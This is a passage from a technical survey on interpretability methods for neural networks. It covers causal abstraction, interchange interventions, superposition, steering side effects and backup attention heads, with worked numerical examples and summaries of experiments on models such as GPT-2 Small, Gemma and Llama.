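| (4, 6) | −2 | 8 | 1% |

The worst-case error is 8 and the average error is 0.13. Neither number is wrong, but the second depends entirely on the probabilities.

Interchange intervention accuracy marks each test as right or wrong and averages over all tests, whichever high-level intervention they use. This average can hide a failure of modularity. If a model has ten variables and researchers swap each equally often, the model can be wrong about every swap of one variable and still score 90 per cent. Researchers cannot establish the worst case by sampling, so in practice most report an average.

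Approximate models are also harder to chain than exact ones. Suppose a model of features is an exact abstraction of the network. If a simpler version of that model is off by at most α, it is also off by at most α as a description of the network. But if the approximation comes first, at the level of activations, a small error can become a large one, because the two levels measure distance differently and activations that are close together may map to features that are far apart.

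### Guarantees for an average

A measured average also has sampling error. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, that is 0.019. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes the formula invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses intervals that hold at every n at once, so that stopping early does no harm. The simplest version has a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 tests.

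The work applies these intervals to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Several methods shrink its second hidden layer from 512 neurons to 64, 128 or 256, and the smaller network serves as the high-level model. Each test takes two images and swaps some of the retained neurons from one run into the other, in both networks. It then checks whether the two networks name the same digit. Each retained neuron has a fixed probability of being in the swap, so these are joint tests. With 256 neurons retained, the estimated accuracies were:

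| How the network was shrunk | Swap probability 10% | Swap probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge neurons using learned linear rules | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three certify at 90 per cent or more when about 26 neurons change together, but none does when about 128 change, so a high score for small joint swaps did not predict a high score for large ones. A likely reason is that the original network still has the neurons that the smaller one dropped, and these keep responding to the first image. The more retained neurons a swap changes, the more they conflict with the dropped ones.

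Fidelity also depended on the measure used. In a separate comparison at a swap probability of 50 per cent, counting disagreements gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a measure based on the predicted probabilities gave 0.578. The difference was larger than sampling error could explain. At swap probabilities of 20 per cent or less, the measures were statistically indistinguishable.

A tighter interval, which accounts for how much the scores vary, needed 64 tests to certify the first method in the table at 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simple interval. Researchers can also focus on edits that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results so that the average still refers to the original mix of edits. Here, this roughly doubled the number of tests needed, to 131, because there were few failures to find.

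The same method works for claims about parts of a language model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. When corrupted prompts disrupted its ability to choose the right name to complete a sentence, restoring 13 heads to their normal values recovered 97.2 per cent of that behaviour. Certifying a recovery of at least 90 per cent took 102 tests. But restoring just three heads recovered 96.4 per cent. These results measure precisely what is enough to restore the behaviour, but they don't show whether the heads' roles can change one at a time.

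### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

An accuracy of 78 per cent could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right about most inputs and wrong about the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by sorting the inputs. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and link two inputs if swaps between them match the hypothesis's predictions in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it.

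In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a comparison between two symbols in the prompt. The model was right 99.7 per cent of the time. They first tested a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a location in layer 7 holds the final answer. Swaps there produced the output the hypothesis predicted about 78 per cent of the time.

Sorting divided the inputs by whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, the final answer equals o₃, which suggests that the location holds o₃. The score fits this explanation well, because if each o is independently true half the time, a location that held only o₃ would agree with the crude hypothesis in 13 of every 16 swaps, or 81 per cent.

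Li and colleagues then made "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable, sorted the inputs again, and recovered the whole formula. The swaps showed that the network did not compute "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which would always have given the same answer.

Another experiment tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, on prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model works out the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the answer there. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The hypothesis held mainly when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and failed for the fourth to the ninth. Accuracy in the good region was 90 per cent when a classifier sorted new prompts by position, and 98 per cent when a classifier used the network's own features.

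The third experiment, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, is harder to interpret. It used a swap trained to change the language associated with a city without changing its country, continent or time zone. The swap's accuracy on new inputs was 14.3 per cent. Sorting found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which about 98 per cent of swaps agreed with the high-level model. But copying the language of one English-speaking city into another leaves the language as English. The high-level model therefore predicts no change, so a part of the network that did nothing would pass the same test.

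Li and colleagues conclude that the learned swap captures a few clusters of cities, not language in general. A region supports a hypothesis only if the variable takes different values within it, as position does in the Gemma experiment.

Limiting a hypothesis to some inputs is legitimate if the limit is part of the claim, as with limits on edits. The classifier helps because it has to sort inputs that weren't used to find the region. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of the hypotheses in these experiments concerned one variable at a time, and they expect large regions to be harder to find when several variables interact.

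### Testing the tests

It is hard to tell whether any of these scores is reliable, because nobody knows the correct high-level model of a language model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose high-level descriptions are well established, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old microprocessor. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished the correct descriptions from deliberately spoiled versions.

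The proposed score, the causal abstraction error, is an average over interventions on random sets of variables, and it also disturbs variables that the high-level model omits. Suppose that in the high-level model y copies m, but the network computes y as "m, or exactly one of a and b". On ordinary runs a and b never differ, so y equals m. Every test that leaves a and b alone agrees with the high-level model, but flipping one of them while m is false makes y true, which refutes the model. Most of the ten systems had no omitted variables to disturb, so the evidence that disturbing them is useful comes mainly from small constructed examples like this one.

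In six such examples, the causal abstraction error detected every mistake and interchange intervention accuracy detected two. The count of two is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a swap. In one example where interchange intervention accuracy missed the mistake, the network computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the wrong model ignores m and computes y = 3x + 2. Copying m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 gives y = 5, but the wrong model predicts 2, so one swap should be enough to detect the mistake.

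One of the two mistakes the score detected concerns a value that the network never produces from any input. Interchange interventions only copy values that the network does produce, so they should not reveal this mistake. Méloux and colleagues seem to have implemented the score in some other way, so their result is weak evidence against interchange interventions in general.

For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a bad description, but rare mistakes need more. If a mistake shows up in a fraction p of tests, about 3/p tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A mistake that shows up once in a thousand tests therefore needs about 3,000. Experiments on small transformers confirmed that the number of tests needed grows with the rarity of the mistake and does not depend on the size of the network.

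### States the network never produces

Instead of swapping whole neurons, researchers can swap only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can go wrong, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) recount in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The chosen direction may combine a direction that later computation ignores with a "dormant" one, which can affect behaviour but does not vary across inputs.

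For example, suppose n and c both hold the input x, d is always 0, and the output is c + 2d, so n doesn't affect the output. We swap along the diagonal between n and d, from a run with x = 8 into a run with x = 2. The runs differ by 6 in n and by 0 in d, and the swap adds the average of these differences, 3, to each variable. So n becomes 5, d becomes 3, and the output is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.

That is what would happen if the diagonal carried x to the output, and it happens for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. But on ordinary runs x reaches the output only through c. Swapping all of n and d makes n = 8 and d = 0, and leaves the output at 2. This larger swap has less effect than swapping the diagonal alone, which is a sign that the diagonal swap has put the network into an unnatural state.

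Makelov and colleagues called such results an "interpretability illusion", and Wu and colleagues disputed their arguments in a 2024 reply. In the example above, the result is an illusion only if it is taken to show that the network normally uses the diagonal to carry x, which is false. Editing the diagonal does control the output, because d affects it.

Researchers do not always keep such claims apart. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. (This was a pilot study that judged claims partly by their verbs, and some of those verbs may just be conventions of the field.)

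Grant and colleagues show that swapping ordinary neurons can also produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps will produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the neurons, because in such a box every value of one neuron already occurs with every value of the other. They also tested three common kinds of edit on trained models, and in each case the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural variation would explain.

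Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer reads only h₁ + h₂, then (9, 1) has the same effect as (8, 2), even if no input produces it. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless only relative to a particular claim. This one doesn't affect a claim about what the layer computes from the two neurons together, but it could mislead someone studying the individual weights. Other departures activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary runs, or change behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the swap with a penalty for moving activations away from natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy.

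Penalizing unnatural states can conflict with testing modularity. In the network that computes max(A, B), A and B are equal on every input, so any edit that changes only one of them creates an unnatural state. If researchers allow only natural states, they must change A and B together, so they cannot test whether the equation for one variable still holds when only the other is changed. Allowing unnatural states makes the test possible, but the result may depend on pathways that the network does not normally use.

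## Features that share neurons

Most of the high-level variables discussed so far had their own groups of neurons. Features in language models usually do not, because a single neuron tends to contribute to many features. Beckers and Halpern describe two simple systems that show what happens when high-level variables share parts.

### Shared mass and shared pixels

An object near the ground has a mass m, a velocity v and a height h. A high-level model replaces these with kinetic energy, K = ½mv², and potential energy, P = 9.81mh. If m = 2, v = 3 and h = 1, then K = 9 and P = 19.62. Doubling the mass doubles both energies.

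Setting the mass alone changes both energies, but under the derived intervention map it counts as no intervention, because any pair of energies is still possible with some velocity and height. Setting the mass to 4 and the velocity to 3 counts as do(K = 18), since the height could still give P any value. The high-level model therefore predicts that P stays at 19.62, but P actually rises to 39.24. Beckers and Halpern avoid these errors by allowing only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, so each one fixes both energies.

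Speeding an object up changes its kinetic energy K without changing its potential energy. Setting K to exactly 18 this way requires a speed of v = √(36/m), where m is the object's mass, so the edit depends on the current state of the system and is not a fixed value.

The overlapping counts of black pixels, mentioned earlier, are a more serious problem because some combinations of their values are impossible. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, the count for the upper half, U, and the count for the left half, L, can each be anything from 0 to 5,000. But the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so U and L never differ by more than 2,500. No edit can make U 4,000 and L 1,000, even if it takes the current state into account.

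Features that share neurons can resemble the energies or the pixel counts, depending on how many features there are.

### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a network stores two features, S and T, in two neurons:

h₁ = S + T

h₂ = S − T

Half the sum of the neurons gives S, and half their difference gives T. Here are three edits to a state in which S is 3 and T is 1:

| Edit | h₁ | h₂ | S | T |
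|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Set h₁ to 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Set h₂ to 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Raise both by 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Setting either neuron alone changes both features, but raising both neurons equally changes only S. Raising both is a distributed intervention, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates, changes one coordinate and converts the result back to the original coordinates. Here the new axes are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees.

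Like the edit to the velocity, do(S = 5) depends on the current state, because it sets the neurons to 5 + T and 5 − T, where T keeps the value the network would have computed anyway. A hard intervention on the neurons would discard that value. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, call an edit that builds a new mechanism from the old one an "interventional".

### Two rules for setting a variable

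An interventional can turn a network into almost anything, so most interventionals do not amount to setting a variable. Geiger and colleagues identify the ones that do by two rules that hard interventions follow:

1. Settings of different variables have the same combined effect in either order.
2. When someone sets the same variable twice, the last setting wins.

An intervention algebra is a collection of edits that combine in the same way as hard interventions. Any sequence of settings in it can be put in a standard form by deleting each setting that a later one overrides and sorting the rest. For example, "A = 1, B = 2, A = 3" reduces to "A = 3, B = 2". Geiger and colleagues prove that sequences treated this way behave exactly like hard interventions on some set of variables, which need not be the model's original variables.

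The digits of a whole number behave as separate variables when someone replaces them one at a time, even though the low-level model has only one variable, the number itself. Starting from 4,725, changing the tens digit to 9 and the hundreds digit to 0 gives 4,095 in either order. Changing the tens digit again, to 1, gives 4,015, and the earlier 9 has no effect on the result.

Flipping a bit breaks the second rule, because doing it twice restores the original value. Steering by adding a fixed vector also breaks it, because adding the vector twice moves the activations twice as far. Such steering shifts a feature rather than setting it to a value, so it is not a hard intervention even when the direction is exactly right.

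The edits to S and T follow both rules, as do the edits that come from any other one-to-one recoding of the neurons.

### Directions at an angle

The directions for S and T are perpendicular. Suppose instead that two features have directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart. Later neurons measure each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction, which gives readout 1 and readout 2. Moving the activations along one feature's direction can set that feature's readout to a desired value, but each unit of movement also changes the other readout by 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees.

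Starting from zero, a researcher tries to set both readouts to 1:

| Step | Readout 1 | Readout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Set readout 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set readout 2 to 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Readout 2 was already halfway to its target, so the last step moves the activations by only 0.5, which adds 0.25 to readout 1. In the reverse order, the result is (1, 1.25). Setting the same readout twice still leaves it at the second value, but the order of edits to different readouts now matters, so these edits do not form an intervention algebra. An experiment that edited one feature and checked only that feature would not reveal the problem, because each edit sets its own readout exactly to its target.

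Moving along a feature's dual direction changes that feature's readout without changing the other's, because the dual direction is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. If the two features point along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), their dual directions are (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15). If both readouts start at 0, adding both dual directions, in either order, sets both readouts to 1.

This repair has two drawbacks. First, a researcher must know the direction of one feature to find the dual direction of the other. Second, the edits get longer as the angle between the features shrinks. Raising a readout by 1 takes an edit of length 1.15 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees, and longer edits are more likely to put the network into a state it never produces by itself.

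### Three features in two dimensions

A network can also represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Two features interfere when their directions are not perpendicular. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) takes both definitions from a 2022 study of toy models by Elhage and colleagues.

Dual directions cannot make features in superposition independently editable. Suppose three features have unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions sum to zero, so their readouts always do too. If readouts 1 and 2 are both 1, readout 3 must be −2. As with the pixel counts, some combinations of readouts are impossible. No edit can raise readout 1 by 1 and leave the other two unchanged, because the sum would then be 1.

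The network can still make good use of the three features. Suppose it adds a feature's direction to the activations whenever that feature is active, and then passes each readout through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

| Active features | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

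When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers each as 0.5, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

The ReLU helps only because the overlaps here are negative. If the directions were 60 degrees apart, activating feature 1 alone would give feature 2 a readout of 0.5, and the ReLU would leave it unchanged. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* accordingly treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind.

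Whether an intervention is modular now depends on what else is active. Replacing feature 1 with feature 2 works perfectly if the other two features are off. But switching feature 2 on while feature 1 is active halves the readout of feature 1, even though the intervention does not target feature 1.

### Why sparsity makes modularity approximate

Features are sparse if each is active on only a few inputs. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability p, independently of the others. When feature 1 is active, the chance that at least one other feature is also active is 1 − (1 − p)². This is 19 per cent if p is 0.1 and 2 per cent if p is 0.01. So if p is 0.01, a high-level model in which readout 1 depends only on feature 1 is right in 98 per cent of the cases where feature 1 is active.

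But when two features are active at once, the readout is still off by 0.5. Sparsity makes this rarer, which lowers the average error but not the worst-case error.

A language model never has just one active feature. It also has far more dimensions than two, so its features can be closer to perpendicular. A result known as the Welch bound limits how close. With d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where d is larger than m, the average squared overlap between two different directions is at least

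(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

For three directions in a plane this is 0.25, or 0.5², so the arrangement above is the best possible. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The bound there is about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.02. These small overlaps add up across the 65,535 other features, so when one feature moves by 1, the squared changes in the others' readouts sum to at least 27 on average.

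Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage. They assume that the output depends on linear readouts, that K features are active at a time, and that the value of an active feature has mean zero and variance V. If an edit changes one feature by δ, the average squared difference between the output it should produce and the output it does produce is at most

C(d − 1)μ(KV + δ²)

where μ is the average squared overlap and C depends on how strongly features affect the output. Sparsity makes K small, which helps with the part of the error that was there before anyone intervened. It does not help with δ², which depends on the size of the edit. (This is only a ceiling, and it ignores any ReLU, so actual errors could be much smaller.)

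Features are sparse on ordinary inputs, but a researcher who switches on several at once can easily create a combination that the network almost never encountered during training.

### Adding arrows between features

One way to make the three-feature model exact is to write the interference into its equations. Let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be the amounts that the earlier layer adds along each direction, and let R₁ be the first readout after the ReLU:

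R₁ = ReLU(Z₁ − ½Z₂ − ½Z₃)

With similar equations for R₂ and R₃, the model correctly predicts the effects of any combination of interventions on the Zs, so it is modular again. But each readout now has three causes instead of one, and the model is no longer simpler than the network it describes. With 65,536 features on each side, the model could have 4.3 billion arrows.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained an extra network, a transcoder, to imitate a language model's MLPs using sparse features, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could then compute a "virtual weight" between any two features, which measures how strongly one would drive the other directly through the residual stream. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. For a feature that makes a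 smaller model name a game, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together, which leaves more connections that make sense. They warn that besides removing noise, the filter ranks some connections with tiny virtual weights near the top.

Filtering out connections between features that never occur together is reasonable for explaining what the network does on ordinary inputs. It is riskier for predicting interventions, because such a connection matters once someone activates both features. A causal model that omits these connections therefore has to be restricted to certain interventions.

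### Searching for separate directions

Researchers usually don't know the directions in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes have the effects that the high-level model predicts.

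Their illustration is a network that computes "P and Q". Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs, rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. Here is an attempt to change only P, from 0 to 1:

| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
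| Base with first neuron swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with rotated first axis swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The high-level model predicts "true", so swapping a single neuron wrongly suggests that P and Q are not separate variables in this network.

Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). With one high-level variable for each pair, swaps along the learned axes reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best result from searching through groups of whole neurons. However, the search could also raise this accuracy for an untrained network if its hidden layer was very large, so a high score does not by itself show that training created the variables.

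They found a different complication in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The search located a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with perfect accuracy. But a second search split that variable almost perfectly into two, one for the identity of each word.

### Facts about cities

Facts about a city are harder to separate than the two equalities in that experiment, which are unrelated. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests edits on entities that each have several attributes, including 3,552 cities with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. For example, an edit might copy a feature from a prompt about Tokyo to make the model place Paris in Japan. The "cause" score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute to the new value. The "isolation" score is the share of cases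 in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta. These are some of the overall scores, in per cent:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same search, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

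A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large collection. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, a 2025 paper, describes its goal as finding a causal abstraction of the original network. The scores here are sobering. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, at least on questions that the model answers correctly, and so would average about 50. The sparse autoencoder falls short of that, and the best method beats it by 10 to 16 points. (*SAEBench* (2025) has since adopted the same test as one of its measures of sparse autoencoders.)

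Isolation improved with depth. For the country feature found by the best method, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

Language could be separated from continent, but no method that learned from labelled examples could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. A sensible high-level model could include an arrow from country to language, so changing the country could change the language without violating modularity. But Huang and colleagues found effects in both directions, and with only that arrow, changing the language would not change the country.

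### Months and hours

Some features in newer models separate much more cleanly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They used distributed alignment search to find one set of directions for the starting month and another for the number of months to add. Copying the starting month from a question about October into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, but only if the edit replaces the month without changing the "two".

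Swaps of this kind were more than 95 per cent accurate for months, weekdays and hours up to the MLP in layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points. By then the model had added the numbers together, so there were no longer two separate variables to change. Claims about whether features can change alone therefore have to specify a layer.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of that layer's neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The neurons form separate clusters that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10, and the clusters write to perpendicular directions. Unusually, these features have separate neurons and don't interfere with each other. They still can't take every combination of values on ordinary inputs, because a sum that ends in 4 has to be even. An intervention could easily set the cycle of length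 2 to "odd" and leave the cycle of length 10 at 4, but no number matches both values.

### Training features to overlap less

One can try to train separate features into a model instead of searching for them. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlaps between features, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and adapted the model around it. They then took 30 word problems about men and 12 features for men's names and, in each problem, swapped every name for every other, which gave 3,960 tests.

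The new name appeared in the answer 62.2 per cent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty. The model's ability to solve the problems did not change significantly.

This shows that edits became more effective, but it is weaker evidence that they became more isolated. The share of the original wording that survived a swap measures isolation more directly. It was 76.3 per cent with no penalty, 74.6 and 73.0 per cent with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3 per cent with the strongest. Isolation therefore seems to have become slightly worse when overlap fell a little and barely better when it fell a lot.

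The task was also an easy test. As Miller and colleagues point out, the name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer, so the calculation never depended on the feature they edited.

### Perturbing attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested predictions about features that do feed into one another. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes include the active features and whose arrows show the effects of one feature on another. They then changed a group of features in the real model, usually by reversing the sign of their activations, and checked whether the downstream features responded as the graph predicted.

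One prompt asked an 18-layer model to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. Suppressing the features for one of the remaining words weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the feature group for "say DA", as expected. Another prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing the features for Jordan or for "sport" greatly reduced the model's confidence in "basketball", but suppressing either group had a comparatively small effect on the other.

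The most informative case is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Here is what the model answered:

| Suppressed features | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |

In the first of these edits, the pathway for the last digit collapsed while the one for size stayed mostly intact, and the answer stayed in the nineties. This is what modularity between the two pathways would look like. The last digit is harder to explain. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9, but by the same logic the other edit should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such numbers. The graph correctly predicted which features would weaken, but not what the model would answer.

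They describe the results as qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. But they held the attention patterns at their original values throughout. In the real network, changing a feature can change where later heads attend, and neither the graph nor the test includes this. They also prevented each edit from having indirect effects within the range of layers they were editing. The results therefore support modularity in a network with frozen attention, which is much easier to achieve than modularity in the real network.

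### Side effects of steering

Steering experiments let attention change in response to the intervention, and they measure the effects on the finished text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling two Gemma models, using 500 concepts and 15 measures. Side effects generally grew as the steering became more effective. One of the strongest methods raised expression of the intended concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

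The comparison also included asking for the concept in a prompt. No method of editing activations expressed the concept more strongly than the prompts did without causing greater side effects overall. A prompt also changes many features, but it does so through the network's own equations, so it produces only combinations of activations that some input can produce.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped the side effects in more detail in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or refusal, and had another model score the text for 67 behaviours. In between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour reliably changed the other, which comes to 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007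 for steering in a random direction.

The size of the overlap between two steering directions predicts the side effects poorly, which suggests that overlap is not their main cause. The cosine between the directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, and the best of several refinements explained 23 per cent. Overlap is also symmetric, so in the example with directions 60 degrees apart, each feature raises the other's readout by the same amount. But steering one of the models toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign.

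So most of the side effects probably come from how later layers process an edit rather than from the angle between two directions. A side effect on a behaviour's value is compatible with modularity as long as an equation fixed in advance predicts it. Much of the pattern is regular, with a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounting for about 64 per cent of the variation in the effects. Ong and colleagues also used only text from the unsteered models to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right 68 to 78 per cent of the time.

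A high-level model with one variable for each behaviour would still need arrows in both directions between many pairs of variables, which creates loops. These loops are a sign that the behaviours are the wrong variables, or at least that each summarises several features that can change separately.

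## Attention-head roles when another head is removed

Attention heads are easier to isolate than features because each head has its own weights and output, so researchers can overwrite one head's output without directly changing the others. But researchers usually describe heads by their roles, such as "copies the name to the output", and a head can appear to change roles when a different head is removed.

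### A head's equation and its role

A head's equation, made up of the two formulas given earlier for its attention weights and its output, gives an output for any residual stream. Researchers infer a head's role by observing it on ordinary inputs, so the role describes its behavior only on the residual streams those inputs produce. Removing an earlier head changes the residual stream, and the equation may then give an output that doesn't fit the role.

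Here is an example with two made-up heads, where x is a positive number in the input:

H₁ = x

H₂ = max(0, x − H₁)

Y = H₁ + H₂

On every ordinary run H₁ equals x, so H₂ is 0. It would be natural to conclude that H₁ copies x to the output and that H₂ does nothing. These are the results of some interventions when x is 1:

| Intervention | H₁ | H₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(H₁ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
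| do(H₁ = 0, H₂ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(H₁ = 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When H₁ is set to 0, H₂ switches from doing nothing to copying x in place of H₁, and the output does not change. The equation for H₂ is still max(0, x − H₁), so the network is as modular as before. The mistake is in the high-level model, which expresses "does nothing" as the equation H₂ = 0.

Removing H₁ alone also makes it look unimportant, and only the joint edit shows that it matters, as with the redundant networks discussed earlier. H₂ can make up for a shortfall in H₁ but can't cancel an excess.

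### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences that break off just before a name. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the next word should be "Mary". On average, the model scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other. The paper traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, including three "name movers" that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

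Removing all three name movers at once, by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, reduced the difference between the two names' scores by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, now had the most direct influence on the answer. All eight had already been doing something before the removal. Four had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong name.

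Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

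After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less.

The MLPs respond differently from H₂ in the example above. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the MLPs' response with one part that adds x to a score and a later part that subtracts 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the first part is removed, the second subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x, even though no part has taken over another's job.

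Rushing and Nanda extended this research to single heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, an effect they call self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

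Researchers also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small sometimes copied names on more general text even when no head had been removed. So "backup", too, is a role that researchers inferred from a narrow set of sentences.

Possible causes of compensation include softmax competition and normalisation. Under softmax, attention that one token loses goes to other tokens. Normalisation rescales what remains in the residual stream after a removal.

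### Varying the size of the edit

Removing a head or neuron shows how the rest of the network responds to that one change, but it cannot show whether a later part switches on suddenly or was responding to the earlier part all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) investigated this by making the change gradually.

One study tested four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of statements that differed in one fact. The models had to judge whether each statement was true. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The study moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on its partner, and measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict.

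The size of the edit, or dose, is λ. It is 1 if the core neurons keep their ordinary values, 0 if they are halfway to their values on the partner statement, and −1 if they reach those values. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later neuron's contribution E approximately follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

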